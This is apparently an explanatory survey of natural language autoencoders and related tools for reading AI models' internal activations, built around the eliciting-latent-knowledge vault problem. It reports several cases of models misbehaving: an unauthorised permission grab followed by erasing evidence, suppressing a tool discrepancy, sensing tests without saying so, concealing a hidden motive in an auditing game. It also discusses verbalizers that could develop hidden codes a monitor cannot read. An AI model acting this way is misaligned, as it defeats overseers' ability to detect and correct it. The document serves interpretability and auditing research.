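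The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each equal gain takes much more training than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

This training removes the main incentive to simulate people, because it doesn't reward explanations for matching what a person would conclude. Some human influence remains through the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt was leading, since it asked Claude to imagine what a model would be thinking, and that this introduced unknown biases.

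Chalnev pointed out a more basic problem. The reward goes to any text that puts the reconstructor into a state like the target's, even if it doesn't describe that state. For example, repeating the original text would earn a high reward.

Chalnev's results show that a round trip can succeed even when the English description leaves out information that was in the activation. When the verbalizer described 1,000 activations, 95.7% of the rebuilt versions were closer to their own original than to any other. But another AI that read the descriptions could tell positive sentiment from negative only 72.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a linear probe on the same activations. Probes did better on all six tasks Chalnev tried. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. For sums with two-digit answers, it never produced the right answer,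 although a probe could read the first digit from the activation perfectly.

### Checking the explanations against other evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with much larger models and looked for independent evidence for the explanations they read from activations. One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation of its activations contained several references to a rabbit.

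To find out whether the model was using this plan, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then added Δ to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a better layer.

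The result could also arise because adding anything derived from the word "mouse" makes a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model acted on. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

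Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one conversation the prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. In all five conversations they examined, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

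This made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The check is convincing because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the network that the researchers could look up. An activation oracle could have helped only if someone had thought to ask it whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

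In the third case, a user asked for the result of a simple calculation and told Opus 4.6 to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model replied 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it was instructed to report results accurately. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

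The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Its answer was true, but the user could not have known that the tool had returned a different answer.

### Measuring an unspoken suspicion

An AI may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one explanation of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

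To measure this, the researchers picked 50 random positions from the model's replies in each transcript and produced an explanation for each. Another AI checked the explanations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A transcript counted as aware if even one of its 50 explanations showed such signs. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the AI grader 97% of the time.

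This rule is very sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The results must therefore be compared with those from ordinary use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of under 1% for ordinary conversations on the company's website.

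The rate was over 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding.

Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement followed:

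- **Tests and real use.** The comparison above was the first manipulation. The measured rate was generally higher on tests, as expected.
- **Steering.** They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference raised the measured rate on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
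- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were too small to mean much.

The first and last of these change the text that the model reads. The verbalizer is also a language model, so if it can roughly reconstruct that text, it might recognise a test for itself. The steering experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the activations directly, in a known direction, and the verbalizer described the change. It still doesn't establish how often the unsteered model had the suspicion, or whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

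Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measurement moves in the right direction. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly. It sampled only fifty positions from a reply of thousands of words, and even the explanations taken right next to the model's open statement of suspicion did not mention that suspicion.

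The researchers could instead have asked the model whether it was in a test. They preferred NLAs partly because the question might prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and partly because a deceptive model might lie. Training rewards the verbalizer for conveying what is in the activation, so it may report honestly even when the model would not. This is the best argument for NLAs as a solution to ELK, but it applies only to information that helps with reconstruction.

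### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help an investigator find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had read invented documents about an Oxford study. According to these documents, the systems that score AI answers in training share 52 peculiar preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and conceal why. (The biased Llama model that Dietz and colleagues used had similar training.)

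The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it could establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented errors in the scoring system. The investigator could talk to the target and, depending on the experiment, search the training data, use NLAs or use *sparse autoencoders*, an older tool that breaks activations down into a fixed set of features.

| What the investigator had | Result |
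| --- | --- |
| NLAs, no training data | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
| No NLAs, no training data | Won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals |
| All the training data | NLAs raised the success rate |
| Only the data from the first stage of training | NLAs gave no benefit over searching |

In a typical win without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found an explanation containing a phrase like "known reward model biases". The result in the last row occurred because the Oxford documents were in the first-stage data and a search for "reward model" found them almost at once.

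This clearly improves on the other tools, which had needed the training data to succeed. But the investigator with NLAs still failed more than five-sixths of the time, and it did not find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The choice of layer also mattered a lot. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual preferences but not the idea that connected them.

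The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned from the Oxford documents. It may have supplied some details from memory when the activation contained only a hint of the subject. That makes little difference in this game, because the target also learned anything the copy remembers. It would matter in the vault, because the owner is asking about one particular diamond.

### Confabulations and hidden codes

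A *confabulation* is a fluent but false statement in an explanation. For example, one explanation for the rabbit couplet contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To find out when confabulations occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims about the text and check each one.

Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations for several of the last ten positions. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to what recurs. Looking for recurring claims doesn't catch consistent mistakes,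 and neither does asking an oracle the same question repeatedly.

The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although one would expect training to favour true claims, because deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these findings are about claims that a reader can check against the text. Nobody has shown that the same rules of thumb work for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the ones that matter for ELK.

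The researchers then looked for the hidden codes that worried ARC. If the verbalizer were passing information through its choice of words or the order of its points, rewriting an explanation should destroy that information and sharply lower the FVE. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but these changes also remove ordinary content.

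This is fairly good evidence against a code in the wording, but ARC also described codes that use arbitrary facts, and a false fact survives both paraphrase and translation. Deleting a false claim related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, so some false claims do help the reconstructor. They could help without being part of a code. In Chalnev's example, "Sarah gives away marbles" correctly conveys that a girl is giving away countable things. The reconstructor can learn to ignore the name and the marbles, but a person would take them literally.

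The English is also not guaranteed to stay readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably lead to hidden codes. The finished verbalizers already quote parts of the original text, and their writing gets worse as training continues.

### What has followed

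Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained permissions it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic's researchers also read explanations while training Claude Opus 4.8, and in some of them the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply had mentioned. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness of tests and grading that it does not always put into words.

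The need for such tools seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey's team has also built a different kind of tool, the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

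Outside Anthropic, Lin and Chanin's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced a website where anyone can try NLAs on two open models, and asked for tests that are hard to game. Auditors will often have to examine a modified copy of a model, and training a new NLA for each copy would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an existing NLA loses little FVE on lightly modified copies. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without retraining, to models that had since learned to conceal a word. The verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

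Bazzani and Mossing designed tests closer to ELK, using Qwen3-8B. They chose facts that the model seems to pick up from a text but can't report well, such as the author's age or native language. When Qwen read explanations of its own activations at a few positions, it nearly always guessed these facts better than when it read the text. An NLA can therefore reveal information that a model has but doesn't use in its answers. However, a better reader could often get the same facts from the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 guessed them from the text much more accurately than Qwen did.

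They also improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and earlier positions, which helped on several tests. To reduce confabulation, they added a short final phase in which Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and likely continuations of it, and rewarded accurate claims. This made false claims much less common. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer mostly learned to be vague. The judge can only check what the text shows, so the text again serves as a kind of answer key. The reward neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, so it doesn't directly help the verbalizer get them right.

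One test was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

On two other tests, scores rose early and then fell as training continued, even though the reconstructions kept improving. One test was about recognising when a book was written, and the other was about how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces such information with details that improve the reconstruction more. Explanations could stop mentioning a theft in the vault for the same reason, if the theft changed the activation only slightly.

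A reconstructor can also reach a high FVE without any explanation. Bazzani and Mossing gave one only the last twelve tokens (words or parts of words) of the original text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

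## Whether the English means what it says

A high FVE shows that the reconstructor can recover an activation from its explanation, but not that a person who reads the explanation will learn anything true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, everyone in an office may know who the nickname "Tiny" refers to, even though he is two metres tall.

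### The relabelling proof

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out. A vocabulary of two words is enough to see why. Suppose the vault's predictor produces the activation (1, 0) when the diamond is there and (0, 1) when it is gone. The verbalizer writes "safe" for the first and "stolen" for the second. The reconstructor turns "safe" into (0.8, 0.2) and "stolen" into (0.4, 0.6), which gives an FVE of 0.6. Now change the pair as follows:

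1. Choose a relabelling σ, which replaces every possible explanation with another and never gives two explanations the same replacement. Here σ swaps the two words.
2. Make the verbalizer apply σ to whatever it was going to write. It now writes "stolen" when the diamond is there.
3. Make the reconstructor undo σ before it does anything else. It now treats "stolen" as "safe" and outputs (0.8, 0.2).

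| Activation | Diamond | Old explanation | New explanation | Rebuilt activation, old and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | There | safe | stolen | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0, 1) | Gone | stolen | safe | (0.4, 0.6) |

With AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, the new round trip is

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The relabelling cancels out, so the FVE is still 0.6, and any other score that depends only on the round trip is also unchanged. But an owner who takes the words at face value is now wrong every time, after being right every time before the relabelling. In full English, σ could swap each true claim about a conversation for a particular false one, and the explanations would still be fluent.

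Denamganaï also proved that a person who takes the relabelled explanations at face value does exactly as well as someone who reads the original ones with the relabelled meanings in mind. An explanation is therefore useful to the extent that the verbalizer and the reader give words the same meanings, and reconstruction doesn't measure this.

The proof doesn't imply that training produces such a code, and there is evidence that it usually doesn't produce an extreme one. The warm start uses ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, Claude's rhyme often changed to "mouse", which would be strange if the reconstructor decoded the word as something else. Denamganaï had an outside model reword 60 explanations. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation by only 2% of the angle between it and the one for an unrelated conversation. But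 about one in twenty moved it by more than a quarter of that angle, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. A code that treated synonyms alike could also pass this test.

### Starting from false statements

In an experiment Denamganaï cites, researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and gave another a warm start on false statements, which Claude wrote to be related to each text but untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning on both NLAs and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in their explanations of 1,000 new texts were plausible, meaning true of the text.

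| | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual start | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False start | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

By the end of training, the NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the other but made less than a tenth as many plausible claims. This shows that the problem can arise in ordinary training as well as in a theoretical construction, though it doesn't directly demonstrate the proof because neither NLA is a relabelled copy of the other.

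The FVE may have been high partly because a small part of each explanation was still true. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA, trained from only the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, which deals with the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have helped, since a made-up fishing village still suggests a text about a traditional craft.

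Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every warm-start explanation. The verbalizer learned to write the sentence, but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the explanations themselves, for example through comparisons to its merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, only two in a thousand mentioned it, and neither expressed any fondness for it.

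An explanation has a limited length, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that other words could use. Praise for Carthage doesn't help, because it is the same whatever the activation, but false statements that vary with the text can remain. The length limit is therefore a little reassuring for anyone who worries that Claude's general opinions will leak into the explanations of another model, but it doesn't help the owner of the vault, who needs to know which specific claims are true.

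All these runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's standard recipe. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in NLAs trained on three open models. As FVE rose, so did a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. On Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly constant.

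The explanations also became more informative during the same training, for example by better distinguishing texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Training apparently adds useful information and false detail together. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These names could help a reconstructor recover that the text had just given an unusual surname with a double *l*, but they would misinform a person about the singer's name.

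### Telling a true account from a close false one

An explanation that contains false claims might still help a reader reject a false account of what the model is doing. Denamganaï tested this by having a language model write a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as its topic or what the user was asking for. The model then changed one or two claims to produce up to eight false versions. If the user was writing an adventure about "reality-shifting", a false version might say it was about time travel. Another language model read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account from among the false ones.

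The rivals can give themselves away, because an edited sentence may sound less natural. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation, and used that score as a floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half. On Qwen2.5-7B, readers of the NLA's explanations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. A gain of 100% would mean that readers ranked every rival below the true account.

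In an easier version, the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, so the reader only had to identify the right conversation. Denamganaï also replaced the explanations with the output of two other tools. One was an activation oracle for Gemma-3-12B. The other was the *logit lens*, which needs no training. It takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the network's last step, which normally turns the final activation into scores for the next word. The highest-scoring words, here the top 30, are those the model seems closest to predicting at that point.

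| What the reader saw | Gain, right conversation | Gain, true account among close rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| NLA, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma | 60% | 19% |
| Logit lens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |

(The transcript row is for the Qwen conversations. The oracle's figures are for the same layer as the NLA, and at its usual layer it did worse.)

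The explanations usually reveal which conversation an activation came from, but they are little help with the details. This fits the way an NLA learns, since its training never requires an explanation to rule out a false account of the same activation. A private language doesn't seem to be the cause. When Denamganaï used the reconstructors as readers, Gemma's reconstructor gained about 18% from Qwen's explanations, as much as Qwen's own did. Gemma's reconstructor had a 12-percentage-point advantage on Gemma's explanations, but that advantage disappeared when the true accounts were in different words.

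The verbalizer is only partly responsible for the low scores. Each explanation is short and may omit the point on which a rival account differs from the true one. That detail may also be missing from the activation, or hard to find there. A linear probe used to recover the conversation's overall meaning from the activation gained only 17% in the harder test. The comparison also puts the other tools at a disadvantage. Oracles normally answer specific questions, but Denamganaï gave this one a single general request, "Describe this text", at a layer where it had no training, and did not show it the accounts.

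Denamganaï proved that an NLA's explanation can't add information about facts the transcript already settles, so nobody needs an NLA to learn them. These facts are still useful for testing an NLA because we know the answers. If it does badly on them, we have no reason to trust it on facts about the model's thinking.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

The second test concerns whether a hint caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. Qwen answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. In one example, the right answer is A, but Qwen chooses B without a hint. When the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, Qwen changes to D, so the hint caused that answer. In the matching control, the professor favours B, which Qwen would have chosen anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the letter it recommended,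 so readers, who don't see the run without a hint, can't tell which answer the hint caused.

Denamganaï used four kinds of hint, including one that revealed a hidden grading function and one that offered information from unauthorised access. The reader had to choose between two accounts, one in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it made no difference. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a reader who knew the subject could use the hint's correctness to guess which account was right. On one set of questions, calling the hint the cause whenever it was wrong would score 0.82 without any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on questions where every hint was wrong.

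The cause was in the activations. Just before the model wrote its letter, a linear probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 and 0.72 on Qwen's two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 on Gemma's. But none of the explanations at that position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. They described the question and the fact that an answer was due. No reader gained more than 8% from the explanations, or more than 5% from the oracle or the logit lens.

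For Qwen, a judge that read only the question and the hint did better than one that read the explanations. It gained 17% on the questions with wrong hints, perhaps by guessing which hints would mislead a model. For Gemma, it gained only 4%.

The explanations taken at the hint's last word did mention the hint in both cases. They described what the model was reading at that point, not how the hint later affected the answer. Denamganaï chose the position just before the letter because the probe worked best there of the nine positions tried, so the probe's scores are probably somewhat inflated. The probe also had labelled examples of this exact distinction, which the verbalizer lacked.

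Bazzani and Mossing suggested that activations may contain little information about whether a hint changed an answer, but Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation. At least in this task, the activations contained the information and the verbalizer left it out. A more likely reason is that the activation differs only slightly depending on whether the hint changed the answer, so mentioning this would hardly improve the reconstruction.

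### Explanations as leads

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who build NLAs, use the explanations to form hypotheses and then check them in other ways, rather than asking anyone to believe every claim. For example, references to Russian led them to the badly translated training examples. With their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% for names and 24% for other details. Someone who follows up four claims about details should expect about one to be true, which is worthwhile if checking takes little effort. Claims that recur at several positions are better leads.

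Explanations can also reveal something that a model hasn't disclosed. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without disclosing it. Explanations of the made-up passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had made nothing up, a judge wrongly saw signs of invention in only about 1% of explanations. A warning with so few false alarms would be useful, although the results varied a lot between training runs, and a careful reader of the whole transcript might also have noticed that the result had no source.

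There is some evidence that the problem is smaller for larger models. Lek and colleagues measured the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models:

| Model | Contradicted or unsupported claims |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% |

The two Gemma models are the best comparison because they come from the same family. The larger one does about seven points better, but Llama, which is more than twice the size of the larger Gemma, does no better. These rates also overstate how often the claims are false. For example, a correct claim that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported because the word isn't in the text.

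This defence works well for an auditor who has other evidence, such as training data, attribution graphs or another run of the model. ELK is about the cases where that evidence runs out. If an explanation of the predictor mentions a stolen diamond, the owner can send someone to look, but the thief's plan may be good enough to fool that person too. An explanation that doesn't mention a theft gives the owner no lead, and the hint test shows how easily an explanation could leave the theft out.

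### Training for faithfulness

Several groups tried in 2026 to make the explanations more accurate. The obvious method is to reward true claims, but when Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, their verbalizer became vague. One of their texts announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and then at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA rewarded for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is safer but less useful.

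*Faithful Activation Verbalization* separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model rebuilds the source text from a single activation, and another answers questions using only the rebuilt text. To improve the first model, the researchers generate eight versions of each text and score them by how well they support correct answers and how many names and numbers they get right. They then train the model to prefer high-scoring versions to low-scoring ones. This raised the overall score of one such model from 0.39 to 0.62 out of 1.

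The test most relevant to confabulation used one-sentence summaries of 250 patients' notes. Older readers, including an activation oracle, invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases. The new method invented one in 10% of cases but gave the correct name in only 3%, so it mostly learned to leave names out. The low rate of invented names didn't come from the preference training, since the rate was only 6% before it. That training also made the model more repetitive, and its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, the same as a model with no information about the patient.

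Like Bazzani and Mossing's reward, this method checks the output only against the text, so it can't reward a true statement about a suspicion or plan that the text doesn't reveal. A model that learned to summarise the text perfectly would receive the full reward.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In an ordinary NLA, the reconstructor makes one guess, and its best guess points toward the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, just as it is for all four, so the verbalizer gets no reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy points roughly north-east, the explanation "east or west"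 rules out north and leaves east, so the verbalizer gets a reward.

Flow-NLAs were about as useful as ordinary ones, and a smaller share of their claims were contradicted or unsupported: 72% instead of 84% on Qwen, 61% instead of 78% on Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% on a third model, Apertus. These rates are still very high. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require claims to be true. The relabelling argument also applies to this reward, because the reconstructor could undo σ before removing the noise.

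*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) abandons fixing the verbalizer and changes the target model instead. Its audit of existing NLAs flipped one claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. Denamganaï reports that it did for only about 2% of the prominent claims. Attempts to train against the problem made the verbalizer collapse or game the new test. The method that worked, RECAP, trains the target model so that a probe can read chosen information from its activations. In a small test environment, RECAP raised the share of this information that an auditor's probes could find from 37% to 100%. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a new verbalizer could then state the information correctly.

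Unlike the other methods, RECAP gives an auditor something to check an explanation against, but developers have to choose the information in advance. An NLA was attractive partly because it could reveal things nobody had thought to ask about, and it is hard to see how developers could choose the facts behind a trick they haven't imagined. RECAP also requires control over the target's training, and nobody has shown that it works on a large model.

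Denamganaï proposes rewarding the verbalizer directly for explanations that let a reader reject close but false accounts. To do this for claims about a model's thinking, someone would first have to know which accounts are true. One suggestion is to alter the activations while the model reads an unchanged transcript, so that the same text accompanies two known internal states. A verbalizer that only summarised the text would then do no better than chance at telling the states apart. The experimenters would need another method to confirm that the change had produced the intended state.

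## Building an AI that reasons in human sentences

All the methods so far begin with a predictor that works in its own terms and then try to translate its conclusions into English. Developers could instead build the predictor so that the hidden variables it reasons with are English statements. The owner of the vault wouldn't need the correspondence c, because "the diamond is in the vault" would already be one of the variables. Imitative generalisation searched for a better world-model for people to use, and risked finding one with no diamond in it. The proposals below instead fix the vocabulary in advance and leave the predictor to work out which statements are true.

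### Forecasts that pass through human terms

A prize-winning entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest splits the predictor into two halves joined by a language interface. One half sees the start of a video and answers questions about it. The other half forecasts the rest of the video, and can learn about the scene only by asking questions. If the answering half simulated a person, it would pass on less than it had worked out, and the forecasts would be less accurate whenever they depended on something a person would miss. Training for good forecasts should therefore favour the direct translator. Extra training on people's answers should keep the exchange in ordinary English.

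The design fails if the forecasting half can ask "What was the input?" and get the pixels, since the answering half could then simulate a person on every other question. The two halves could also develop a code. Limiting the length of answers and penalizing questions that no person would ask would make both harder, but short answers may also make the forecasts worse. According to the Alignment Research Center, tampering makes more answers available for use in a code, because the video then leaves many facts open. One of those facts is whether anybody has tampered, so the two halves could use even that answer, the one the owner most needs, as part of the code.

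Another proposal routes part of the predictor's computation through a model of a human mind, a fixed copy of a person's Bayes net. Partway through a forecast, an encoder writes the predictor's state into this human net. The net draws inferences, a decoder translates the result back into the predictor's terms, and the predictor finishes the forecast. A reporter answers questions by reading the human net. During training, the encoder writes to the net at random times, so that it can't translate properly for forecasts but improperly for questions. An encoder that only simulated a person would waste the time spent in the human net and make the forecasts worse.

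But the encoder can cheat more usefully by computing what a set of imaginary extra cameras would show and giving those pictures to the human net. In ordinary scenes, the pictures give the net about as much information as a translation would. If a thief's trick would also fool the imaginary cameras, the net infers that the diamond is there, even though the predictor has computed that it is gone.

The human net has a practical advantage because developers can stop using it for forecasts after training, whereas the language interface restricts every forecast. But both proposals share a weakness, which is that they reward passing on useful information, and a detailed record of observations is useful even if it contains no conclusion about the diamond.

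### Facts and communications

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a more elaborate design called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025, led the work. The predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is a fixed set of n records and P₀ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor *disinterested* because nothing in its training rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer.

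Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so they learn to write what people would write. Scientist AI is supposed to learn from people's writing without imitating it. Before training, a process called *contextualisation* puts every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems become *factual statements*. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said what, where and when. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a fact. A forecast that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 becomes a record that a certain source made it, which is true even if the forecast is wrong.

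The claim that the world will in fact warm that much becomes a latent variable. Nobody has observed whether it is true, so the predictor has to estimate its probability. The claim has the same grammatical form as a measured fact, so the owner of the vault can ask about the diamond itself or about what somebody will say about it.

Take the earlier case in which the video shows a diamond, and the AI puts the probability of a theft with a faked camera at 90%. A guard watches the same video and is about to write in the log. Suppose the guard will write "the diamond is in the vault" 99% of the time if it is there, and 95% of the time if a thief has faked the camera. Then

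P(the guard says the diamond is in the vault) = 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.954

"The diamond is in the vault" has a probability of 10%, and "the guard says the diamond is in the vault" has a probability of about 95%. Once the guard writes that the diamond is there, the second sentence is certain, but the probability of the first rises only to 0.099 / 0.954, or 10.4%, because the guard was almost as likely to write this if the diamond was missing. If the guard had taken the diamond out and given it a test that a fake would pass only 5% of the time, the same report would raise the probability to 69%.

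All this depends on putting the records into the right form. When a diamond appears on the screen, the measured fact is that the camera produced a certain image. If the contextualiser recorded "the diamond is in the vault" as a fact in scenes where a thief had fooled the camera, the predictor would learn from the kind of mistaken label that favours a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it.

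### How a hidden statement earns its place

The predictor can answer a question directly or by way of other statements. In the indirect method, another model called the *Explainer* proposes latent statements that bear on the question, such as "somebody has tampered with the camera". The predictor itself estimates how likely these are to be true, and how likely the answer is in each case. The system then averages:

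P(y) = Σ P(z) × P(y | z)

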